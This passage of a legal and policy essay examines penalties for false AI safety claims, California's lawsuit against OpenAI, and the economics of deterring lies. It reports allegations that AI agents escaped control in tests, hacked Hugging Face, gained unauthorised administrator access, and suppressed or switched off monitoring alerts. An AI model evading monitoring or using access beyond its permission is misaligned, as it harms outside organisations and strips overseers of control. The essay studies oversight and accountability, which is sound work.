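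The government would have to connect the false sentence in the system card to a payment, for example by showing that the developer had submitted the card with its bid. The sentence must also have mattered to the purchase, a test the Supreme Court called "demanding" in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). If officials kept paying after they learned that the sentence was false, a court would treat that as strong evidence that it did not matter to them. A low price can also weaken the threat, because damages are three times the government's loss. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, so damages for the loss of one agency's payment would be $3.

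### How the laws compare

The table sets these laws beside SB 53 and Article 101 of the EU AI Act.

| Law | State of mind | Audience | Main remedies | Who may sue or impose them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1001 | Knowing and wilful | Federal government | Prison for up to five years; fines | Federal prosecutors |
| FTC Act, section 5 | No intent needed | Consumers | Order to stop; penalties mainly for breaking an order | FTC |
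| California Unfair Competition Law | No intent needed | The public | Injunction; restitution; up to $2,500 per violation | Attorney General and some local prosecutors; private parties who lost money or property, but not for penalties |
| Rule 10b-5 | Scienter | Investors | Damages; fines; repayment of profits; prison for wilful violations | SEC, federal prosecutors, investors |
| False Claims Act | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Federal agencies as buyers | Three times the loss, plus a penalty per claim | Justice Department; private individuals on its behalf |
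| SB 53 | No intent needed, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt | Anyone | Up to $1 million per violation | California's Attorney General |
| AI Act, Article 101 | Intent or negligence | European Commission | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

SB 53 probably fits the example best. The sentence is about agents escaping control, and the writer did not check it, so the developer could hardly call the sentence reasonable. The developer might still argue that the tests posed no risk of a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 requires. A claim under California's Unfair Competition Law would avoid that argument, but the penalty for each violation is much lower.

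### California's investigation of OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He accuses the company of misleading the public about how safely it tests its most capable models, and of testing them without adequate safeguards. No court has ruled on these allegations.

In August, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. His office subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued seven weeks later.

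The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI allegedly answered the state's subpoenas with some public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that the company repeatedly obstructed the state's investigations.

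OpenAI denies it. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

If the state's account is right, OpenAI's answers gave little information but were not necessarily false. A company that replies with its own blog posts makes few new statements that investigators could prove false. The European Commission could fine a provider for an incomplete answer to a request under Article 91. In California, a company that gives too little information risks a court order before it risks a substantial penalty, so the ban on misleading statements can do little about a company that says less.

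### More than 80 losses of control

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's staff during the investigation that its agents had slipped out of its control more than 80 times in tests. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. The admission seems at odds with the state's claim that the subpoenas had produced mostly public material, though OpenAI may have given the figure in a briefing instead.

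CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That wording could suggest 80 comparable attacks, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that these are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. A "loss of control" could mean anything from an agent that visited a forbidden website to one that broke into another company. Without a definition and a list of incidents, nobody outside OpenAI can say how serious the typical case was or whether the count is complete.

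The number is still some evidence about disclosure. OpenAI had been publishing reports about its agents' misconduct since the summer, but a government investigation obtained a higher figure than those reports contained. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a figure to its investigators, so 80 is more likely to be too low than too high.

### The statements that California calls misleading

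The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured its users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products. The most important of these alleged assurances were that OpenAI monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage in the real world. According to the complaint, OpenAI in fact failed to follow its internal policies and continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient.

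The state alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. An earlier incident, in June, involved non-public data on Australian government websites. Agents also allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also cites an early October report in which OpenAI said agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

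NPR reports that after the attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This admission may be the best evidence on monitoring. If OpenAI was publicly describing strict oversight during that period, the state could show a judge a simple contradiction. It would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended to deceive.

OpenAI has plausible defences, and much will depend on the exact wording of its statements. Courts often treat a company's vague praise of its own product as sales talk that no reasonable person takes literally, and "robust" is close to such praise. "Constant oversight" is closer to a factual claim, but the phrase comes from the state's summary, and OpenAI's own wording may have been more cautious. OpenAI could also argue that its assurances covered only released products. The state itself alleges that OpenAI puts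 safeguards in its public models and deliberately leaves them out of some experiments.

Readers may also have misunderstood what monitoring involves. Johnson notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. A company that did this could truthfully say it monitored its tests, while readers assumed that people were watching. The Unfair Competition Law covers true statements that are likely to deceive, so the state could still win, but it would need to show what ordinary readers understood.

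The state cannot yet prove much of this from OpenAI's records. It makes its allegations "based on information and belief", the usual legal phrase for facts that a party believes but does not know first-hand. Many of them rest on reports by OpenAI, journalists and outside researchers.

### Why the state used older law

The state brings two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one under the law of public nuisance, but no direct claim under SB 53. It could still rely on SB 53 through the "unlawful" prong of the Unfair Competition Law by arguing that a breach of SB 53 is itself unfair competition. But neither the summary at the start of the complaint nor IBTimes UK's account of the two claims mentions SB 53. IBTimes UK says the unfair-competition claim concerns misleading statements and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

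The state could also pursue that second allegation under California's computer-crime statute, which bans unauthorised access to computers. But the statute requires the defendant to have acted knowingly, which could be hard to prove when the company says its agents broke in on their own.

SB 53 would have been a poor fit for most of the case. It took effect only in January 2026, and the complaint concerns assurances OpenAI made over many years. At a hearing on 10 August, an official of the Office of Emergency Services confirmed that the law had not required OpenAI to report the attack, according to Mission Local. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A direct claim under SB 53 about misleading statements would have been possible, but OpenAI could have argued that the agents never posed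 a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The larger problem for California is that SB 53 punishes misstatements and broken promises, while the state also wants to change how OpenAI runs its tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the think tank Encode AI, made a similar point in September, before the lawsuit, when he told Mission Local that the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required companies to take additional measures to prevent losses of control. Public nuisance law can partly fill that gap because it concerns dangerous conduct, whether or not the company said anything false about it.

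Older law also helps the state because the Justice Department's task force is looking for state AI laws to challenge. A law that has applied to every business in California for decades is much harder to challenge than SB 53.

The drawback is that each penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is small. The state would need 400 violations to match the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. It could easily reach that number if a court counted each customer who saw a misleading statement as a violation, as the Johnson & Johnson ruling suggests it might. If the court instead counted each blog post or report as one violation, the penalties would be trivial for OpenAI. The state can also ask to amend its complaint later. For instance, it could seek to add an SB 53 claim if internal documents support the Midas Project's accusation, reported by Fortune (2026), that OpenAI broke its published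 framework.

### The public nuisance claim

A public nuisance is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. California courts require the harm to be substantial and unreasonable, which involves weighing it against the social value of the conduct. The state argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's value. NPR reports that the state raised the danger of cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and banks.

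Public nuisance law was first used against problems such as blocked roads and polluted water, and courts disagree about how far to extend it. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later agreed to pay $305 million. In 2021 a California judge rejected a similar claim against opioid makers, partly because the local governments suing had not shown that misleading marketing caused improper prescriptions.

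The OpenAI case avoids that problem of proof because the alleged danger comes from the tests themselves, not from what people did after reading an advertisement. But most of the harm the state fears has not happened, and OpenAI will probably argue that a nuisance requires more than possible harm. The number of known incidents helps the state, especially if the full list shows that many of them affected outsiders.

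If the state won only on nuisance, the case would make testing safer but do little to deter false statements, because the court would not have had to decide whether OpenAI misled anyone.

### What the state wants, and OpenAI's reply

The complaint's title lists abatement (an order to remove the nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. NPR writes that the state also wants "monetary damages", but the title does not list damages. IBTimes UK describes the money claims as penalties of up to $2,500 per violation against each defendant, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and disgorgement (the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct). The defendants are OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 other people or companies that the state may name later.

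The injunction could matter more than the money. It would require OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53 does not let state officials write such rules for a developer. But a judge would have to decide how much monitoring is enough, and someone would have to check that OpenAI complied, which would again require technical staff.

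Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could also produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Discovery may be the state's best chance to learn what the subpoenas did not reveal. It would also go beyond the independent reports OpenAI has cited in its defence. According to Mission Local, the outside researchers whom OpenAI allowed to investigate the attack agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. Myrow cautions that a settlement before trial could keep much of the evidence from the public.

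OpenAI replied that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that all major AI developers have found. Pusateri told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He said the company would keep working constructively with the Attorney General's office.

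Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems broke into places they should not have, which might help OpenAI argue that its testing was no more unreasonable than its rivals'. This does little to answer the claim about misleading statements, because a failure in Anthropic's monitoring would not make OpenAI's assurance about its own monitoring any truer. OpenAI's openness after the attack is not a complete answer either, since the state is mainly suing over what the company said before it.

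### The FTC and other states

The FTC is investigating the AI industry as a whole. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry, according to a Reuters report of 30 September, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Myrow describes it as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to Axios in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). Myrow also warned that such investigations can take years.

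If Axios is right, the FTC is probably interested in more than one incident. Its legal theory is likely to be consumer deception, so it would have the same problem as in the system card example of showing that customers cared about how a company tests its models. An industry-wide inquiry has an advantage over California's suit because the FTC can compare how several companies describe similar safeguards and ask each for the underlying records.

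Other states began with a letter to OpenAI on 4 August, in which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from other states criticised the company for not confirming that its test environment was isolated. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they asked the company to stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show that they were safe, and to protect employees who report harmful conduct. The letter could not compel OpenAI to comply. Myrow reports that 15 states besides California have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. This demand has more force, because courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit.

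At least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT before California filed its case, according to the Associated Press. The states allege that the chatbot harms children and deceives adults, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

On 1 June, Florida sued five OpenAI companies and chief executive Sam Altman personally under a combination of older laws. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the complaint has ten counts and relies on the state's consumer protection law, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's maximum. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the defendants put speed and profit ahead of safety, disregarded warnings from experts inside and outside the company, and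 falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe.

These chatbot cases should be easier to prove than California's. Users have records of their own conversations, so a state can compare what the chatbot told people with what OpenAI promised about it. Customers also have an obvious reason to care whether a product they use is safe for their children. California has to prove that OpenAI misdescribed tests that no customer saw, and OpenAI still holds most of the relevant records.

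## When a penalty makes lying a bad bet

Premise 3 of the argument for relying on penalties is that the penalty exceeds the gain from lying. That is not enough to deter lying, because a company that expects nobody to find out can ignore a fine of any size. The penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it must exceed the gain.

### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard test in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He treated an offender as someone who compares the gain from an offence with the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. On this view, the threat of a penalty deters a false safety statement when

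p × F > g

where p is the detection probability (the chance that someone finds out the falsehood and proves it), F is the penalty and g is the gain. A company with a 10 percent chance of paying $600 million expects to lose $60 million on average. It should refuse to lie for $50 million and accept for $70 million. The formula assumes that the company cares only about the average outcome, which is roughly true of a large company facing a fine it can afford.

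The detection probability covers every step between the lie and the payment. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that somebody exposes the lie, a 50 percent chance that the regulator then brings a case, and a 60 percent chance that it wins. The detection probability is then 9 percent.

A company's gain from lying is the difference between what it would earn by lying and what it would earn by telling the truth. Suppose a company has $20 billion in yearly turnover, or about $1.7 billion a month. If admitting a dangerous capability would delay its next model by a month, and that model would raise revenue by 3 percent, lying would earn it about $50 million more, ignoring the cost of running the model.

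### The maximum penalties

The table applies Becker's condition to this company, assuming a single violation and a court that imposes the maximum penalty. For the two bills that would set daily penalties, it also assumes the violation lasts a year.

| Law | Status | Maximum penalty | Detection probability that deters a $50 million lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | In force | 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Above 8.3 percent |
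| California, SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | None is high enough |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | None is high enough |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | None is high enough |
| New York, RAISE Act 2.0 | Proposed | $1 million a day for a first violation, $3 million a day for later ones | Above 14 percent (first violation) |
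| US Senate, AI Risk Management and Security Act | Proposed | Reportedly $250,000 per violation per day | Above 55 percent |

If a company gains $50 million from a false statement and the maximum fine under Article 101 is $600 million, lying loses money on average once the chance of paying that maximum exceeds 8.3 percent. Under SB 53, the same company would still finish $49 million ahead even if it were certain to pay for one violation.

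New York's penalty clause, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), covers misleading statements by large frontier developers, missing documents, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework. Even the higher caps that Governor Hochul negotiated down, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), would not have deterred this company. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois law follows New York's penalties and, like California's, bans misleading statements with a good-faith exception, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From January, one false sentence on a company's website could break all three state laws, but the company would owe at most $3 million if each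 state counted a single first violation.

The two bills would considerably change what a company risks by lying. RAISE Act 2.0 would bring the fine for a repeat violation to $90 million over 30 days, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that the federal bill comes from three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. The federal bill's penalty figure is less certain because it comes from Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, an article on a small news site that also misdates the EU's August requests for information to 1 September. Mills writes that a new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set standards and companies would face penalties for breaching them, so a lie might be penalised only if the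 standards forbade it.

Article 101 is by far the strongest of the laws already in force, but three features of its cap limit that strength. One is uncertainty about whose turnover counts. The article refers to the provider's turnover, which the law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, reads as the turnover of the whole group. For a subsidiary with $2 billion in turnover inside a $100 billion group, the maximum fine is $60 million if only the subsidiary's turnover counts and $3 billion if the group's does. To deter a lie worth $50 million to the company, the probability of detection would need to be 83 percent in the first case and 1.7 percent in the second.

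For a start-up with turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million. That is large relative to a small company's sales, but the company may be raising billions from investors, and a false safety claim that helps it close the deal could be worth much more than the fine.

The capped fine also fails to deter a lie whenever the gain is larger than the fine. If each month of delay costs the example company $50 million, a lie that avoids more than a year of delay is worth more than $600 million, and the fine alone cannot deter it even if detection is certain. A developer that believes the first company to release will win the market may put the gain even higher. Exposure could also lead customers to leave or the Commission to restrict the model, and for gains this large, deterrence would have to come mostly from those consequences.

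### How courts count violations

The state caps apply to each violation, so the total penalty depends on how violations are counted, and SB 53 has no rule for counting them. At the maximum penalty, California would have to penalize more than 50 violations to outweigh a $50 million gain if the company were sure to pay, and more than 600 if the probability of detection were 8.3 percent.

If the company were sure to pay, New York would need 18 violations to make lying a bad bet, with $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other 17, or $52 million in total. But section 1427 does not define a "subsequent" violation. It could mean any further false statement, or only one that a company makes after a court has penalised it before. Under the second reading, the same 18 statements might cost no more than $18 million. A judge could also reasonably treat 18 copies of one sentence as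 a single violation.

New York avoids this problem in its law on social media companies' terms of service, which allows a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day and counts a violation for each day that a company misrepresents required information (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1103*). A company that left a misrepresentation uncorrected for a year could owe about $5.5 million, over five times the RAISE Act's maximum for a first false statement about catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act counts by the day only for registration, where it allows a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to correct false information (New York State Senate's *Section 1428*, 2026). The registration document lists owners, addresses and contacts, and contains no safety information.

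Daily penalties suit false statements fairly well, because the penalty grows the longer a lie goes undiscovered, which partly makes up for the low chance of discovering it. They deter less when a lie only needs to last a short time. At $1 million a day, a company that gains $50 million from a release and is caught within seven weeks still profits.

Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state would need more than 20,000 violations for penalties to exceed $50 million. The judge in the Johnson & Johnson case counted ten times that many.

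### What a company would actually pay

Regulators and judges seldom impose the maximum. Under the RAISE Act and SB 53, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. Under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

The requirements that a fine be proportionate and dissuasive can conflict. Becker's condition implies that the fine should exceed the gain divided by the probability of detection. If only one lie in ten is detected, a fine must exceed $500 million to deter a lie that gains the company $50 million. The company would argue that a fine ten times its gain is disproportionate. This argument has some intuitive appeal because the court sees only the exposed lie, not the nine that stayed hidden. EU courts have long let the Commission consider deterrence when it fines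 cartels, so the Commission could defend a fine that is a multiple of the gain, though probably not any multiple.

In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it during the review of the WhatsApp takeover, which gives a rough idea of a realistic fine. That was about 0.44 percent of Facebook's turnover, although the merger rules allowed up to 1 percent for each of two infringements. At the same rate, the company in the example would pay $88 million, and the probability of detection needed to deter it from lying would rise from 8.3 percent to 57 percent.

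Delay also weakens the threat, because the Commission has five years to impose a fine. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a $600 million fine in five years is worth about $373 million today, which raises the threshold to 13 percent. Growth in turnover may offset this, because in EU competition cases the "preceding" year is normally the one before the decision. If a company's turnover grew by 10 percent a year, its maximum fine would grow at the same rate.

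### The inspection game

Becker's condition takes the probability of detection as given, but a regulator partly chooses that probability by deciding how often to check companies' statements. The regulator has little reason to check companies it believes are honest. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game, a model they developed in the 1960s to study how inspectors should police arms-control treaties.

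A company decides whether to lie, and at the same time the regulator decides whether to check. If the company lies, it gains g. A check costs the regulator c and finds a lie with probability d. If the check finds a lie, the company pays the penalty F and the regulator gains b, the value of catching the lie.

| | Regulator checks | Regulator does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Company lies | Company gets g − dF; regulator gets db − c | Company gets g; regulator gets 0 |
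| Company tells the truth | Company gets 0; regulator gets −c | Company gets 0; regulator gets 0 |

Suppose lying is unprofitable when the regulator is certain to check (dF is more than g), and checking a company known to be lying is worth the cost (db is more than c). Then no fixed pair of choices can last. If the company always tells the truth, the regulator saves money by never checking. But if the regulator never checks, the company does better by lying. Checking then becomes worthwhile again, which makes honesty the better choice again.

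The only equilibrium, meaning a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour, is one where both sides are unpredictable. If the regulator checks a share q of statements, a lie earns g − qdF on average, while the truth earns nothing. The company is indifferent between them when

check rate: q = g / (dF)

If the regulator expects a share r of statements to be false, an average check earns rdb − c, so the regulator is indifferent when

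lying rate: r = c / (db)

With a gain g of $50 million, a penalty F of $600 million and a chance d of 0.5 that a check finds the lie, the check rate is 50 divided by 300, or one in six. If d is only 0.05, the expected penalty for a lie that the regulator checks is $30 million, which is less than the gain, so the company lies even if the regulator checks every statement. For any check rate to deter lying, a check must have at least an 8.3 percent chance (50 divided by 600) of finding the lie, which is Becker's threshold again.

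The kind of check therefore matters. If the check is a test of the model, d could be high for a lie about what the model can do, but it is close to zero for a lie about past escapes or staff conduct.

### Why a bigger fine may not reduce lying

Suppose a check costs $1 million and the regulator values catching a lie at $20 million, though the second figure is bound to be a guess. If d is 0.5, the lying rate is 10 percent. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

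| Change | Check rate | Lying rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 percent | 10 percent |
| Fine doubles to $1.2 billion | 8.3 percent | 10 percent |
| Cost of a check halves to $500,000 | 16.7 percent | 5 percent |
| Chance that a check finds a lie rises to 0.8 | 10.4 percent | 6.3 percent |

Doubling the fine halves the number of checks but doesn't change the amount of lying, because the fine appears in the formula for the check rate and not in the one for the lying rate. A larger fine deters companies at first, but the regulator then notices that its checks find less and moves staff to other work until lying is as attractive as before. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result around 1990, and criminologists have argued about it since.

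The result assumes that the regulator cares about the cost of a check and the value of a discovery but not the size of the fine. This describes the AI Office fairly well if its fines go to the EU budget, as Commission fines usually do. A regulator that kept the proceeds, or whose officials advanced their careers through record fines, would value a discovery more as fines rose, so a larger fine would reduce lying. The model also works better for thousands of taxpayers than for a handful of AI developers. With so few companies, the regulator can't observe a stable lying rate, and one exposed lie would change how it treated all of them.

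Even so, the model is a useful warning to legislators who raise a fine to spend less on staff. It also supports measures that make checking cheaper or better, such as access to a company's own logs or tests that the regulator can reuse. New York's RAISE Act is a modest example. Under section 1428, large frontier developers share the cost of administering the Act, so the state's budget does not have to cover their supervision. The state's Attorney General also announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

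### Committing to a check rate

The regulator can avoid this problem by announcing a check rate in advance and keeping to it. The mathematician Michael Maschler analysed this case in 1966. Suppose the AI Office commits to checking one answer in five at random. With the figures above, a lie costs the company an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × $600 million, or $60 million, and gains it $50 million, so the company always tells the truth. A larger fine is now useful, because at $1.2 billion the office could get the same result by checking one answer in ten.

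This would not take an enormous staff. If six developers each made ten testable claims a year, checking one in five would mean 12 checks. If each check took one person about 16 weeks, as assumed earlier for testing an escape claim, the 12 checks would occupy four or five people full-time. Checks that require biologists would take longer.

It is harder for a regulator to keep checking companies' statements than to promise to do so. Once every company tells the truth, the checks will find no violations, and a budget official will ask why the office spends $12 million a year on them. Cutting the checks saves money immediately, while the damage comes later. A regulator that wants companies to believe the checks will continue therefore has to limit its own freedom to cut them, for example by publishing the rate of checks and letting an outsider draw the sample.

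A legislature can do this by writing checks into the law. Of the three states, only Illinois requires annual independent audits of large developers' compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. But McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that failing to obtain the audit carries the law's ordinary penalties. A company that gains $50 million from a lie could skip its first audit and risk only a $1 million penalty. The EU has a large penalty but no fixed rate of checks.

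RAISE Act 2.0 would combine the two, since it would also require annual audits by state-licensed auditors. According to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would let regulators scrutinise how companies develop their models and could limit the computing resources they use. PYMNTS reports that it would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, which would include well-funded start-ups with too few customers to meet a revenue test.

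### Which statements to check

Random checks treat all statements alike, but people have more to gain from some lies than from others. The economist Robert Townsend studied this problem in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In a typical application, an investor finances a project whose profits only the borrower can see, and the investor can pay to inspect the books. Under the best simple contract, the borrower owes a fixed sum, and the investor saves money by inspecting only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay it. A borrower who pays in full has no reason to lie, so the investor doesn't need to inspect.

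A regulator should check the statements that benefit the company if they are believed, such as a report that its model is harmless, which spares it extra duties and bad publicity. The regulator can usually believe a developer that reports its model can help someone build a weapon, because that report brings both. Article 92 makes it harder to check reassuring statements, because it allows compliance tests only when the regulator has insufficient information, and a detailed reassurance may look sufficient.

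Two of Townsend's assumptions fit AI badly. He assumes that an inspection always reveals the truth, but a test can miss a dangerous capability. He also assumes that the investor will keep its promise to inspect, even though a borrower who expects an inspection will already have told the truth. The AI Office would face the same commitment problem. Townsend noted that random inspections might be cheaper than inspections that are certain to happen, and Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that in a wide range of cases they are. For the AI Office, this would mean checking a random sample of the reassuring claims and few of the admissions.

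### Rewarding companies that report themselves

A regulator can also encourage honesty by charging a lower fine to companies that report their own violations, an approach Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analyzed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A company with a 10 percent chance of a $600 million fine expects to lose $60 million, so it will report its violation if the fine for doing so is $59 million. Deterrence hardly changes, but the regulator learns of the danger sooner and no longer needs to investigate the companies that confess.

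Without such a discount, a large fine for the underlying violation gives the company a reason to lie. Suppose the Commission asks a developer about a risk that it failed to reduce, in breach of Article 55. An honest answer could cost the full $600 million. A successful lie costs nothing, but if the lie is detected, the company may owe one fine for the breach and another for the false answer. Article 101 does not state whether the cap applies to each fine separately. If it does, lying has a lower expected cost unless the chance of detection is above 50 percent. If one cap covers both fines, lying has a lower expected cost unless detection is certain. A reduced fine of $60 million for admitted breaches would lower these thresholds to 5 and 10 percent.

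Article 101 does not list confession among the factors that affect a fine, but the Commission could consider it under its duty to set a proportionate amount. Under *Orkem*, the Commission probably cannot force a company to admit that it broke the rules, which gives it another reason to offer a lower fine in exchange for an admission.

The state laws create the same problem on a smaller scale. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking a commitment and up to $1 million more for lying about it, so a company that cares only about minimizing penalties will lie unless the chance of being caught is above 50 percent. In New York, the lie might count as a later violation with a $3 million penalty, which would lower that threshold to 25 percent.

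A reduced fine for confessing attracts only companies that fear discovery, since a company that sees no chance of being caught expects to pay nothing if it stays silent. A reduction from one regulator also does not bind the others. California's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own published reports, and every other developer can see how the state used them. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests but lets officials pass them to other state agencies and the federal government (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company deciding whether to confess has to consider what all of these agencies might do.

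### Objections to enormous, rare fines

Economists have found many reasons why rare checks backed by enormous fines work badly, although Becker's condition seems to make them the cheapest policy. Checks use up staff and computing, while a fine only moves money from a company to the government. To deter a lie worth $50 million with a 1 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion, a quarter of the example company's yearly turnover.

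Some companies could not pay a large fine. Shavell called such companies "judgment proof" in a 1986 article. Once a fine exceeds everything a company owns, raising it further adds no deterrence. A start-up that will go bankrupt unless its next model succeeds has little more to lose from a $5 billion fine.

James Andreoni argued in 1991 that raising a fine lowers the chance of a conviction, because courts demand stronger proof when the punishment is severe. This would matter a great deal in AI cases, where the facts are technical and the company holds most of the evidence. Under Article 101 the Commission needs to prove only negligence, but few officials would want to defend a multibillion-dollar fine for negligence alone.

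If every lie carries the maximum fine, a company risks no more by telling a large lie than a small one. George Stigler made this point about crime in general in 1970. It applies with some force to SB 53, which has the same $1 million cap for a false claim about a minor procedure as for one about a bioweapons test. Both could draw the full fine, and only the court's view of their severity would make the fines differ.

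Large fines also make concealment more valuable. A company that fears a $5 billion fine will spend more on lawyers and may keep fewer records of what its agents do. With fewer records, the company's own safety team would know less too.

Finally, developers may not take a fine seriously if nobody has ever paid one. The Commission had announced no fine under Article 101 by early December 2026, so developers have no record from which to estimate the probability of detection, and an executive under pressure to release a model may treat a small, unknown chance as zero. The executive may also not bear the cost, because a fine falls on the company and its shareholders. By the time it is imposed, the person who approved the statement may have collected a bonus for the release and moved to a rival. RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to certify the company's filings, which would give at least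 one named person a reason to question the engineers before signing.

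## How false statements come to light without government tests

A regulator that never tests a model can still learn that a company lied about it. The detection probability in Becker's condition includes every way the lie could be discovered, and many of these involve people or organizations outside government, such as engineers, hacked companies, customers and auditors.

### Employees

An engineer who ran a safety test knows whether the published result is right without needing legal power to see the logs. California's general whistleblower statute bars employers from punishing employees who report to a government agency or a manager what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. SB 53 made it illegal to mislead people about catastrophic risk or to violate a published framework, so the older statute now protects reports of both. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower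 Protections in SB 53*, employees can for the first time correct their company's claims about its safety framework with legal protection, but only by going to the government. Neither law protects an engineer who takes the same facts to a journalist.

SB 53 also gives "covered employees" the right to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this group could include everyone who works on information security or only a few people on a safety team. How broadly the term is read matters mainly for dangers that the company has never described, because a false statement is already a breach.

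According to AGORA's copy, the statute also bans contracts that stop covered employees from making these reports. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone accused in them. If a covered employee proves that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

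These protections do not cover contractors or outside evaluators, although developers often hire them to attack models and look for weaknesses. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so the main deterrent is an employee's lawsuit for damages.

The AI Office's channel is open to more people. It launched at the end of November 2025 for employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Informants can stay anonymous while they answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The channel should help with the main weakness of Article 91, that the Commission has to specify the information it wants, because an informant can tell the office which log to ask for.

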